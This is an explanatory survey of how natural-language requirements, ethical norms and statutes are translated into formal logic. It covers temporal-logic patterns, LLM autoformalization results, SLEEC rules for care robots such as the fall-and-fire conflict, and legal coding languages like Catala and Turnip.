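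A difference of one step can also change whether a formula is true. If the robot is in the room when the alarm sounds and no nurse is there yet, the strong and weak formulas are both false, however quickly it leaves. Adding the operator X ("at the next step") before the inner bracket gives the robot one step to get out, and the engineer decides whether a step lasts a second or a minute. In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) find three readings even of "every request is followed by a grant", because the grant may come in the same step, in the next one, or at any later time. They conclude that such translations have no authoritative right answer, since each reading can be correct under some unstated assumption.

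Suppose "alarm" is true for as long as the bell rings, while "nurse" is true only at the moment she walks in. If the bell is still ringing one step after she walks in, the rule starts again and keeps the robot out until another nurse arrives. The engineer can avoid this by defining "alarm" as the moment the ringing starts. Chechik and Păun's *Events in Property Patterns* extends a standard set of LTL templates to cover such changes in truth value.

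### Patterns and restricted English

Requirements engineers, whose job is to work out what a system should do, dealt with these problems long before language models. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, begin with a rule for a lift. Between a call at a floor and the doors opening there, the lift may arrive at that floor at most twice. Let "away" be short for ¬atfloor ∧ ¬open, and "there" for atfloor ∧ ¬open. Even with these abbreviations, the rule in LTL is much longer than the sentence:

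G((call ∧ F open) → (away U (open ∨ (there U (open ∨ (away U (open ∨ (there U (open ∨ (¬atfloor U open))))))))))

The symbol ∨ means "or". LTL has no operator for counting, so the formula lists the permitted sequence: away from the floor, at it, away, at it, away, with the doors free to open at any stage. A limit of three arrivals would need two more nested untils. "F open" creates a loophole because it makes the limit apply only if the doors eventually open. A lift that stops at the floor a hundred times without ever opening its doors doesn't break the rule.

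Dwyer and colleagues collected templates for common requirements, called patterns, so that people don't have to write such formulas themselves. Two examples are absence (something doesn't happen) and response (one event always follows another). The user combines a pattern with one of five scopes, which determine when the rule applies: always, before an event, after an event, between two events, or after one event until another. The last two differ only if the closing event never comes, when "between" imposes nothing but "after–until" keeps the rule in force. The nurse's rule is an absence, so "between" gives the conditional formula and "after–until" gives the weak until.

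No scope turns an absence pattern into a strong until, so if the nurse wants a guarantee that someone comes, she has to add a second requirement that a nurse comes after every alarm. Keeping the two requirements separate is an advantage because the hospital can assign the second to its staff rota instead of the robot.

Patterns preserve the structure of a sentence and give the stakeholder a short list of choices about time, but they also fix some choices by default. For example, a scope includes the step at which it starts and excludes the one at which it ends. Dwyer and colleagues chose this convention because it is fairly easy to encode and was the most common in the specifications they studied. Of the 555 specifications they collected from at least 35 sources, 92% fit a pattern. Those specifications came from verification papers, tool builders and student projects, so the figure shows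 how well the patterns cover what users of formal tools write, but is little guide to how many of a nurse's wishes would fit.

In *VISPEC* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015), the user picks an operator on screen, such as "always" or "eventually always", and then fills in the time bounds in a sentence with blanks, so "soon" has to become a number of seconds. The number still adds something the original sentence didn't specify, but at least the stakeholder can supply it.

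In NASA's FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), the user writes requirements in FRETish, a restricted English with fixed places for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. The nurse's rule would be roughly "when alarm the robot shall until nurse satisfy not inside". The tool then generates formulas in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) explains that other programs check these formulas, including for realisability, which means that some system can meet the requirements whatever its surroundings do. The strong until is not realisable as a requirement on the robot alone, since the robot can't make a nurse come.

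Restricted English keeps the requirement readable and lets the stakeholder make the decisions by choosing words. But according to Newcomb and Ochoa, the writer has to know the template, the assumptions behind it and the cases it can't handle. A nurse is unlikely to learn all this for one sentence, so in practice an engineer would rewrite it for her.

### Goal models

Patterns and FRETish start from a sentence that is already specific. Goal models start from a broad aim. In KAOS, a method that Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed in the 1990s, engineers split a goal into subgoals until a single agent, human or machine, can take responsibility for each. "Patients are safe in an emergency" might split into three parts:

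- the alarm sounds when a patient is in trouble
- a nurse comes within three minutes
- the robot keeps out of the way until then

The monitoring device, the staff and the robot each get one part of the requirement, and the engineers can then write the requirement as a temporal-logic formula. The model now explicitly includes the question of whether a nurse must come, and somebody is responsible for it.

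The model also preserves the reason for the rule, which none of the formulas above contains. If the hospital later gives the robot a defibrillator, the engineers can see that keeping the robot outside might no longer serve the aim. Stakeholders have to judge, each time a goal is split, whether the subgoals are enough to achieve it. They also have to supply the three-minute figure or accept someone else's.

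Eric Yu's i* framework, also from the 1990s, includes soft goals, which are aims with no clear-cut test of success, such as "patients don't feel abandoned". The modeller links design choices to a soft goal with labels such as "helps" or "hurts". For example, a robot waiting silently outside the door might hurt this one. The soft goal stays in the model, where people can argue about it, but a verifier working from the formulas doesn't check it.

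### Automatic translation

Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal one, could spare the nurse and the engineer most of this work. He, Bartocci and colleagues made an early attempt with *DeepSTL* (2022), which translates English into signal temporal logic (STL). They had too few real pairs of sentences and formulas for training, so they analysed 130 published specifications, generated random formulas of similar kinds and produced English sentences from them. This worked well for patterns that the training covered thoroughly. But a sentence made from a formula already contains everything the formula needs, so translating it doesn't require working out what "soon" means.

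Later systems scored higher. *Safe Autoformalization* mentions a fine-tuned model from 2023 that exceeded 95% accuracy, and *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports an average gain of 5.49% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Translation into branching-time logic, which a town would need for "a drone can always reach a safe landing place", has been less accurate. Newcomb and Ochoa cite a system that reached 46.4%.

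Sentences from real requirements documents are a harder test. Newcomb and Ochoa gave 15 of them to six general-purpose language models, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. About three quarters were correct. GPT 5.2 did best with 83%, and GPT 5-mini did worst with 63%. All six models are older than the current generation, which probably does better. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement. The most common mistake, in 32 formulas, was to leave out part of the sentence. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that models sometimes leave part of a statement unformalised.

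Complicated sentences weren't always the hardest. The models never failed on a rule about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens. They did worst on two sentences about who may do what:

- One allowed a manual override except under two named conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. Models tended to write that the override is permitted if neither condition holds. That leaves out what happens when one of them does hold, so a system that always permits the override satisfies the formula. Four of the six models never got this sentence right in five attempts.
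- The other let only the person who started a call talk, while everyone else could listen. Here 27% were correct, because many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

Two sentences are a small sample, but people often include permissions, exceptions and roles when they state values. The drone-town resident's wish about the school has the same form. A formula that merely permits medicine flights there would omit her main point, that all other flights are forbidden.

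Producing a grammatical formula is easier than producing the right one. Andresel and colleagues tested four small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Without extra help, the best model wrote syntactically valid LTL for 95.7% of 70 requirements but matched the expected meaning for only 68.5%.

The sentence itself may also lack information the formula needs. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested a translator on aerospace requirements and found that the most common failure was ambiguity or missing context, especially about timing. Models then tend to default to "eventually", which sets no deadline. If the nurse had said "the robot leaves when there's an alarm", a translation using "eventually" would allow the robot to leave the next day.

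Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, have the program ask the user before it translates. It detected vague or ambiguous requirements with an average accuracy of 90.9%, and its formulas were 12.57% and 13.92% more accurate than the previous best on two benchmarks. In their worked example, the user says that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The program asks by how much, and when the 30 seconds start. The user answers 0.5, and from the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The program then writes:

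F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

This formula doesn't match what the user said. It counts the 30 seconds from the start of the recording instead of from when x₁ exceeds 0.2, and it replaces a decrease of 0.5 with a value below 0.5. Both errors arose in the translation to the formula, after the program had asked the right questions and recorded the answers correctly in English.

### Sorting out what a model can verify

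Most translators produce a formula for any sentence they receive, but Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, filter the requirements first. A language model extracts requirements from a description of robots working with people in a coffee delivery, a guided transport or a factory. It then sorts them by whether the formal model of the scenario can verify them, and translates only the verifiable ones. The translations are queries for the verification tool UPPAAL about the probability that something happens within a time limit. For comparison, the researchers wrote their own list of 71 requirements and judged 52 of them verifiable.

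| Stage | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | three descriptions containing 71 requirements | 28 of the 71 missed; 10 of the 55 extracted requirements matched nothing on the list |
| Sorting | the 71 requirements | 49 kept and 14 dropped correctly; 3 dropped and 5 kept by mistake |
| Translation | verifiable requirements, needing 72 queries | 69 valid; 56 judged correct (77.8%) |

The discarded requirements can be counted at the sorting stage. Even if every stage worked perfectly, 19 of the 71 requirements (27%) would never become a formula. The pipeline drops qualitative design aims, properties the model can't observe, and events outside the model, such as physical damage. A richer model could restore some of this content, but a qualitative aim would first need a proxy.

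The filter records a reason for each requirement it drops, so a stakeholder could object. Extraction leaves no such record, although it lost more requirements than the filter would drop. The language model also invented plausible-sounding constraints that were not in the description, such as a safe following distance. Somebody reading only the final queries would not notice the missing requirements or the invented ones.

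The five unverifiable requirements that passed the filter could each end up with a formula that only appears to check them. Tagliaferro and colleagues expect later checks to catch these requirements, but they haven't shown this because they tested each stage separately on correct input. Multiplying the success rates of the three stages (61%, 94% and 78%) suggests that about 44% of the verifiable requirements would come through correctly, or about a third of all 71. This rough estimate counts partial matches as successes and assumes that the errors are independent.

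The translation score is also uncertain because the same language model wrote the queries and judged those that differed from the reference answers. It accepted all 25 such queries in the factory scenario but only 3 of 12 in the guided transport scenario.

### Values that stay beside the requirement

These tests started from requirements, which engineers had already written as things a system should do. *HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) starts a step earlier, with the values of the people a system will monitor. In its example, a system tracks factory workers by GPS while they are in dangerous areas. An engineer writes this requirement in a controlled language, a restricted English that a program can parse. Each stakeholder then attaches a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 56 and a short explanation. The worker chooses freedom and writes, "I do not want to be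 identified while being tracked." The manager chooses authority, because the system will help find out who was accountable for an accident.

Only the tracking requirement is in a form that could go on to a formal stage. The worker's sentence stays next to it as a comment. A dashboard scores the conflict between the two values at 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on their distance on Schwartz's map of values. The score ignores the workers' explanations, so a worker who chose freedom but didn't mind being identified after an accident would get the same result. Pfister and colleagues intend the score only as a guide to what stakeholders should discuss, and it may be good enough for that.

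The worker's comment could be made more formal than this. Temporal logic can state "the system never stores a name with a location", and a program can check it. But that condition would frustrate the manager, so somebody has to decide between the worker and the manager before an engineer can write it down. A value therefore sometimes remains a comment because a disagreement is unresolved, and a more expressive logic wouldn't help. Other statements, such as a wish to feel trusted at work, would remain comments even if everyone agreed, because no event in the system's records corresponds to them.

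Requirements that can be written in the controlled language can also lose detail. Of 84 requirements that Pfister and colleagues hadn't used in developing the language, 66 fit fully, 15 partly and 3 not at all. In an earlier test, a requirement to count a person's steps during the day became one to track the number of steps every day, because the language has no way to state a duration. The person wearing the sensor could then be monitored around the clock instead of only in the daytime.

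Pfister and colleagues describe a framework by Perera and colleagues that connects values to design choices more directly by combining Schwartz's values with goal models. Each requirement supports or opposes particular values, and the framework estimates how well a set of design choices satisfies each stakeholder. Like soft goals, this helps people consider values while choosing a design, but it doesn't turn those values into conditions a verifier can check. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) reports that two Italian projects, Halo and Robochor, are still investigating how to specify people's ethical preferences alongside robots' missions.

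## From ethical principles to rules with exceptions

The factory worker's wish not to be identified stayed a comment because nobody had a procedure for turning it into a condition that a program could check. The SLEEC method offers one. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, and the method, which researchers centred on York and Toronto have developed since 2022, comes with its own rule language and checking tools. It is the most complete attempt so far to take values from ethicists, lawyers and users into a language that a computer can verify. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, divide it into five stages:

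1. Developers list what the system can sense and do.
2. Stakeholders name the principles at stake, choose a proxy for each, tie the proxy to a capability and write rules.
3. Tools look for clashes and gaps in the rules, and the stakeholders repair them.
4. Engineers build the rules into the system's training and into guardrails that monitor it in use.
5. A verification tool checks a model of the system against the rules.

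Trouble at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) illustrate the second stage in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* with a robot that helps people dress at home. They start with the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven principles, which include justice, gratitude and not doing harm, and add from law and AI guidelines others such as autonomy and privacy. They deliberately leave the list unranked. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers then discuss how each of the robot's capabilities could serve or threaten each principle.

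A robot has no sensor for autonomy, so the group uses the user's assent and instructions as proxies, both of which voice recognition can detect. One proxy for privacy is that nobody sees the user undressed, which the robot can protect by controlling the curtains and calling support staff without video. If a principle needs something the robot can't do, the developers may have to add a capability. They may also remove one, such as a camera that threatens privacy.

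The people who discuss the principles also discuss the proxies, which is an improvement on the kidney study. But Townsend and colleagues concede that a set of privacy rules won't capture everything that respect for privacy involves.

The group's first rule might be that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects the user's instructions but could expose someone who is undressed, so the group adds a defeater. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. A second defeater overrides the first, so if the user is also highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all. Townsend and colleagues don't expect the list of defeaters ever to be complete. They cite the philosopher John Horty's doubt that anyone could write a rule with all its exceptions built in.

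Rules in the language have the form "when … then … within … unless … then …". A rule's trigger and response are events, which happen at an instant, such as a request or a phone call. Its conditions use measures, which are facts the robot can look up, such as whether the user is dressed.

### What "unless" leaves open

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens if B is true. Under this translation, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not require the robot to keep them closed for an undressed user. Most people who hear the sentence will assume that it does, but Troquard and colleagues argue that it only suggests this. Someone who says "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" can add, without contradiction, that she may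 join remotely from Rome.

In the SLEEC language, too, a rule stops applying when a defeater has no response of its own. A robot that opens the curtains on an undressed user therefore complies with "open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed". To forbid this, the rule's author has to add "then do not open them". Language models left out the corresponding clause when they translated the rule about manual overrides, and a lawyer or carer writing a first rule could easily do the same.

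Two defeaters in a row can cause worse problems. DAISY, a system that guides patients through triage in a hospital emergency department, has a rule against examining patients of a certain religion "unless userDirectsOtherwise unless medicalEmergency" (an example in Feng, Marsso and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*). As Calinescu and colleagues describe the language, either exception is enough to suspend the rule. But in the formula that Troquard and colleagues give for the curtain rule, the second exception counts only if the first already applies. Under that reading, DAISY may not examine a patient in a medical emergency who hasn't directed otherwise. The difference does no harm in the curtain rule, because a dressed user gets open curtains under either reading. For DAISY it could lead to a patient's death, and the English wording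 doesn't show that the rule can be read in two ways.

Both translations also treat "highly distressed" as either true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can hold to a degree. That suits distress better, but someone must then decide what sort of voice counts as distressed to degree 0.7.

### A fall and a fire

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the method with ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

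- Fire rule: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- Fall rule: when someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent; in that case, do not call for 4 minutes.

The second part of the fall rule stands for autonomy, with assent as the proxy. Each rule looks sensible alone. But suppose the user falls while cooking, tells the robot not to call anyone, and then the pan catches fire. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall, the fire rule requires a call between minutes 1 and 3, and the fall rule forbids one until minute 4. The robot must break one of them. The same happens whenever the alarm comes within two minutes of the fall. If it comes at minute 3, the robot can wait out the ban and still call before minute 5. (The paper's commentary mentions an alarm within three minutes, but the rules as written clash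 only within two.)

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to 1 minute. The table shows the effect when the user refuses help, with times counted from the fall.

| Smoke alarm sounds | Time left for the call | With a 4-minute ban | With a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds before the fall, no call yet | 0 to 0.5 minutes | impossible | impossible |
| At the moment of the fall | 0 to 2 minutes | impossible | possible after minute 1 |
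| 2 minutes after | 2 to 4 minutes | impossible | possible at once |
| 3 minutes after | 3 to 5 minutes | possible after minute 4 | possible at once |

The shorter ban removes the clash whenever the fall comes first. The clash can still occur when the alarm comes first and the robot has used most of its two minutes. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm would avoid this, but the rule doesn't require that.

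The bigger problem is that the repaired rules omit the reason a fire should override the refusal. Nearly anyone would say it should, since the user was refusing help with a fall, not asking to be left in a burning kitchen. The rules instead cut the protection for refusals from four minutes to one in every fall, including the great majority with no fire. After that minute, the robot may call even if the user doesn't want it to. If the fire service later asks for alarms to be passed on within 30 seconds, the rules will conflict again, and an engineer who sees only the numbers won't know which one was supposed to take priority.

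Adding "unless there is smoke" to the ban wouldn't fully work either. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the language so that the robot reads a rule's measures once, when the rule's trigger occurs. If the fire starts a minute after the fall, the robot has already checked for smoke and the ban is in force. It might be better to split the call into two events, one for medical help and one for the fire brigade. The user's refusal would then cover only the call for medical help, for the full four minutes. Somebody would first have to notice that the single event "call emergency support" covered both kinds of call.

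Calinescu and colleagues do mention the priority later in the paper, when they describe the guardrails. They say the robot won't call without assent unless a "higher-priority trigger" such as the smoke alarm applies. No rule in their revised set states that priority, so the checking tools can't take it into account.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, propose a way to preserve the reasons behind stakeholders' decisions. They consider a care robot whose user refuses medication, where the right response depends partly on whether the medicine is critical. The stakeholders decide what the robot should do, and it only carries out their decision. They map the information and options they considered on a "decision ladder", a diagram from the psychology of decision-making, and then write the outcome as defeaters.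 The diagram records their reasons, so someone could consult it before changing a number. The paper claims only that stakeholders should choose as reasonable and responsible people would, not that their choice is morally correct.

### How the checkers work

Two different methods find such problems. The first translates each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a notation for systems that interact over time, in which an event called "tock" marks each passing unit of time. A program called a model checker then runs the processes for two rules side by side to find conflicts and redundancies between them. In the fall and fire example, one process can't pass the deadline without a call and the other doesn't allow the call, so the pair gets stuck. The model checker reports the events that led to this point.

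The second method translates the whole rule set into first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists". The fire rule becomes "for every alarm at time t, there is a call at some time between t and t + 2". A solver then searches for a history of events that satisfies all the rules plus one extra statement, which varies with the type of problem being checked for.

| Problem | Extra statement | Sign of the problem |
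|---|---|---|
| Conflict in all situations | The rule's trigger occurs | No history fits |
| Redundancy | The rule is broken while all the others hold | No history fits |
| Insufficiency | Something undesirable happens | Some history fits |
| Over-restriction | The system does something it exists to do | No history fits |

The rules for the fall and the fire conflict only in some situations, so detecting the conflict takes a harder search. The solver looks for a sequence of events in which a rule is triggered when other rules already block its response for the whole time allowed. Feng, Townsend and colleagues prove that the conflicts the solver reports this way are real, but it doesn't find every kind of conflict.

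When no history fits, the tool uses the solver's proof to highlight the clauses responsible. When one does fit, the tool shows it as an example of what the rules still allow.

Checking for conflict and redundancy requires only the rules, but for the other two checks, people also have to supply the undesirable event or the purpose. In ALMI's case, the purpose was to get help for someone lying unresponsive on the floor. Such a person can't assent, so the fall rule forbids the robot to call for help during the first four minutes. The repair limits the ban to responsive people, so the robot needs a new capability to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and listening for a response.

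### Nine case studies

Feng, Townsend and colleagues tried the logic method on 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI, DAISY, a forest-protection drone and a tool that monitors drivers' attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool needed less than a minute per system. Its results add up to 68 problems that the stakeholders accepted as genuine, though the paper's abstract gives 62:

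- 38 insufficiencies
- 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations
- 8 redundancies
- 2 cases of over-restriction

The 20 conflicts are the best evidence for the tool. Each depended on two or three rules and two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, so a person reading the list would struggle to spot it. The insufficiencies were often questions about values more than errors of logic. For instance, the stakeholders had to debate whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. They dismissed another six alleged insufficiencies as spurious. Most repairs added a rule (60%) or refined one (23%).

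The tool found no rule that conflicted with others every time it applied. The other 2024 study, by Feng, Marsso and colleagues, shows that this was partly because the solver treats the names of events as unrelated labels. If a low battery triggers both "MuteNotifications" and "SendUserWarning", for example, it finds no conflict. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4, suggest relations between events and between measures in the same nine systems. It proposed 103, and the stakeholders accepted 53. With these added, the solver found 13 more problems, including six rules that could never apply without a conflict. Five of the six were DAISY's. The stakeholders had missed them in their own review.

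In the same study, a lawyer and a doctor followed the method's steps for a robot that supports people with dementia, without the checking tools. They produced 57 rules, too many to validate by hand, and the tools later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies among them. Two groups that used the tools throughout finished with 26 and 28 rules and no unresolved problems, though the work took at least twice as long. The groups worked on different systems under different conditions, so the comparison is only suggestive. In both studies the stakeholders were also co-authors of the papers, although they hadn't developed the tools.

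### Explaining a conflict in ordinary language

A model checker's report of a conflict is hard to read. It might consist of "DetectUserFallen", an emergency level and a row of tocks. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) pass this output to a language model along with the rules and a description of the system. The language model describes the scenario in ordinary English, names the rules involved and suggests two repairs.

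Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair four faulty rules. Each group fixed all four with the tool and two of four without it. They used the tool first, then worked on a different system without it, so practice should have helped them in the unaided round, but tiredness may have hurt them. With only two groups, the result suggests little more than that the tool is worth testing properly.

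Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, improved the logic tool's reports by hiding irrelevant measures. All four people who tried the new version understood and resolved problems faster than with the old one, though part of the gain came from auto-completion.

Speed is risky here because a language model that suggests two repairs can easily suggest something like the shorter ban, which removes the conflict but leaves out the reason. The study measured whether the groups removed conflicts, but not whether the repaired rules matched what the groups thought the robot should do.

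### Building and verifying the system

Once the rules pass the checks, engineers connect each event and measure to something in the robot, such as a fall detector or the outcome of a short dialogue. They train the robot on examples labelled as complying with or breaking the rules, and they add guardrails that can block or require an action while the robot is running. The guardrails are separate from the rest of the software, so engineers can update a rule without retraining the robot. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that SLEEC rules govern responses to particular conditions and don't determine a system's overall objectives. For example, a guardrail that stops the robot from opening the curtains can't determine which of two permitted ways to wake someone is kinder.

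In the final stage, engineers describe the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language that a tool translates into tock-CSP. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot is slow to abandon its current task. The verification tool finds that if the user falls while the robot is fetching pasta ingredients, five minutes can pass before it calls for help, one minute more than the fall rule allows. The engineers have to change the design.

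### When the proxy misses the value

The checkers compare rules with other rules and with purposes and concerns people have written down, but they don't check whether a proxy matches the principle it stands for. The tool flagged the case of the unresponsive person only because someone had listed helping such a person as one of the robot's purposes. If nobody had, the rules could have passed every check, and the robot would have treated silence as a refusal.

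Spoken assent can fail to reflect a user's autonomy in other ways too. ALMI is meant for people with cognitive impairments, and its developers chose its tasks with an Alzheimer centre in Barcelona. After a fall, a user may say no because they are confused and don't understand the question, or because a relative in the room doesn't want an ambulance to come. The robot records a refusal in both cases. Because the robot checks for assent only once, at the fall, the original four-minute ban still applies if a user refuses help and then asks for it a minute later. The robot would have to ignore a clear request because of a rule written to protect the user's autonomy. Calinescu and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty when they describe consent as an ongoing process that a robot must track.

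When this kind of failure occurs, they propose going back to the stakeholders, who can change the rules, the proxies or the robot's capabilities. If the team can't find a stable combination of rules and capabilities, it should halt the project. The grounds for cancelling include disagreement among stakeholders, the cost of a missing capability, and a robot that is no longer useful once the team has removed everything objectionable. They consider cancellation a good outcome because it stops the team from deploying a system that could violate people's norms, and because it may reveal where regulation is lacking.

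Unlike most methods for specifying AI systems, this one includes a point at which the right decision is to build nothing, and it deserves credit for that. But its test for stopping is weaker than it looks, because a rule set can be stable either because it states what people want or because nobody has yet described the case in which it goes wrong. The shorter ban on emergency calls would count as progress towards stability, although it protects refusals less than the original rule did. A developer who has already paid for the robot will also be tempted to choose repairs that make the conflict disappear over a conversation that might end the project.

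Calinescu and colleagues list the sufficiency of a rule set as an open problem. They call for deliberative methods that stakeholders could use to agree on which values take priority, and for formal criteria for deciding when to stop.

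## From legal text to executable rules

A team that writes rules for a care robot has to agree on the principles first. With a statute, legislators have already done much of that work. They have debated what matters, voted, and published the result in prose that officials and courts must follow. Programmers have been turning statutes into code for forty years, which makes law the longest-running test of whether a collective decision about values keeps its meaning when it is formalized. For taxes and elections, public records also show what officials decided, so researchers can check the code against those decisions instead of relying only on their own reading of the law.

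The best-known early attempt dates from 1986, when Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four co-authors wrote a large part of the British Nationality Act as a logic program, a list of facts and if–then rules from which a computer draws conclusions. Under one rule, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect is a British citizen if either parent was a citizen or settled there at the time. According to *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026), this work is the source of the idea that coding a statute is a way of analysing it, because the coder has to settle points that the prose leaves imprecise.

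### How coded law handles exceptions

Under the British Nationality Act, an abandoned newborn found in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Logic programs handle this phrase well because they treat a statement as false whenever they can't prove it. The baby is a citizen until somebody enters evidence about the parents. The same shortcut is dangerous elsewhere. If people lose a benefit when their savings exceed a limit, the program would pay it to everyone whose savings hadn't been entered.

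Later languages treat exceptions more explicitly. *Catala*, by Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), presents a programming language for statutes that are "algorithms in disguise", such as tax and benefit rules. They tried it on section 121 of the US income tax code, which covers profit from selling a home. In simplified form, a seller who has lived in the home long enough pays no tax on the first $250,000 of profit, but the limit is $500,000 for married couples who file together and meet further conditions.

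The statute gives the general limit first and changes it afterwards. Someone who tested *Eiger* (2022), another system for writing regulations as code, remarked that code often puts the special cases first. Catala keeps the statute's order. The coder enters $250,000 as the default and $500,000 as an exception to it, each next to the paragraph it comes from. The program uses the default unless an exception applies, in which case the exception's value replaces it. If two exceptions apply and neither is an exception to the other, the program stops with an error, which is inconvenient but prevents the order of the lines in the code from deciding a person's tax.

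Catala is mainly for calculations, whereas much of the law concerns what people must or may do. Defeasible deontic logic was built for that. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use it for an Australian consumer code on telecommunications. Simplified, two of its rules on complaints are:

r₁: complaint ⇒ [F] close

r₂: complaint, consent ⇒ [P] close

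r₂ > r₁

[F] means "forbidden" and [P] "permitted", and the last line ranks the second rule above the first. A supplier may not close a complaint unless the customer consents. To reach a conclusion, the program needs a rule for it whose conditions all hold. It must also show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either has a condition that doesn't hold or is defeated by a higher-ranked rule. If two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, the program draws no conclusion.

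In any of these languages, the coder must still decide what an exception in the statute means. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) recounts the legal scholar Layman Allen's finding that "unless" in an American patent statute, as in rules for robots, leaves open what happens when the exception applies. Allen also counted eight possible readings of a section on when a seller may cancel a sale, because three of its conditions could each be read in two ways. Courts usually adopt only one of the eight because other sections of the act support it, but a coder who translates one sentence at a time lacks that context.

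"Rules as Code" is a movement in government that doesn't prescribe a programming language. Some teams code statutes already in force, while others write the code and the bill together. If the coder can't tell which of two exceptions takes precedence, the drafter of a new bill can add a sentence to settle it, but the coder of an existing statute has to pick one. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, cites the legislative drafter Matthew Waddington's view that the code should be traceable to the legislation and shouldn't add assumptions about how to implement it. Experiments suggest that it is very hard to translate legislation into code without adding content.

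### Three coders and one copyright act

In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in Turnip, a language based on defeasible deontic logic. In the first week, each worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, which cover research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on terms, then worked alone on three other sections, about what copyright is and what infringes it. They had up to 7.5 hours of coding time each week.

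A program then compared each pair of files by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number of items in the two files. The researchers also "cleaned" the files by standardising spelling and tense, removing words such as "the" and repairing rules that wouldn't run, then compared them again. The table gives the average for the three pairs, with the range in brackets.

| | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
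|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% (0–11.5%) | 57.6% (51.9–63.0%) |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.6% (30.1–56.1%) | 84.9% (81.2–87.6%) |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% (0–3.0%) |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.9% (10.6–28.6%) | 38.7% (26.9–53.5%) |

Most rules still differed despite a shared vocabulary and tidy files. The meeting's benefit is less certain, because the second week covered different sections and there were only three coders, who already knew each other's work.

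A more basic objection is that the figures compare the text of the rules. One coder's "if A or B, then C" doesn't match another's pair of rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", although they always give the same answer. In *ICAIL 2021*, the blogger gauntlet173, who practices legal coding, pointed out that different code doesn't necessarily behave differently. The percentages can't show whether the coders' rules do, but one published pair of encodings gives a partial answer.

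It concerns the exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of a work, which covers literary works "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions. Another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs, and a line ranking the exception higher. Witt and colleagues call both approaches technically sound. If the other conditions hold, the logic gives these results:

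| What the program knows | Single rule | Rule with exception |
|---|---|---|
| The work isn't a computer program | the right exists | the right exists |
| The work is a computer program | no conclusion | the right doesn't exist |
| Nothing either way | no conclusion | the right exists |

The two versions agree only in the first case. The coders were probably thinking about style when they chose between them, but in the last row the choice determines who has the burden of proof. Under the single rule, the owner gets the right only after somebody establishes that the work isn't a computer program, while under the separate exception the owner has the right until somebody shows that it is one.

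The coders also divided the text differently. For the exception covering "research or study", one coder used a single term for both purposes, while another wrote eight terms, such as "produced by a person lecturing in a course of study". An Australian court once considered research and study separately, so the single term loses a distinction that can matter. Where the act lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" have regard to, one of the three coders entered them as plain facts instead of obligations.

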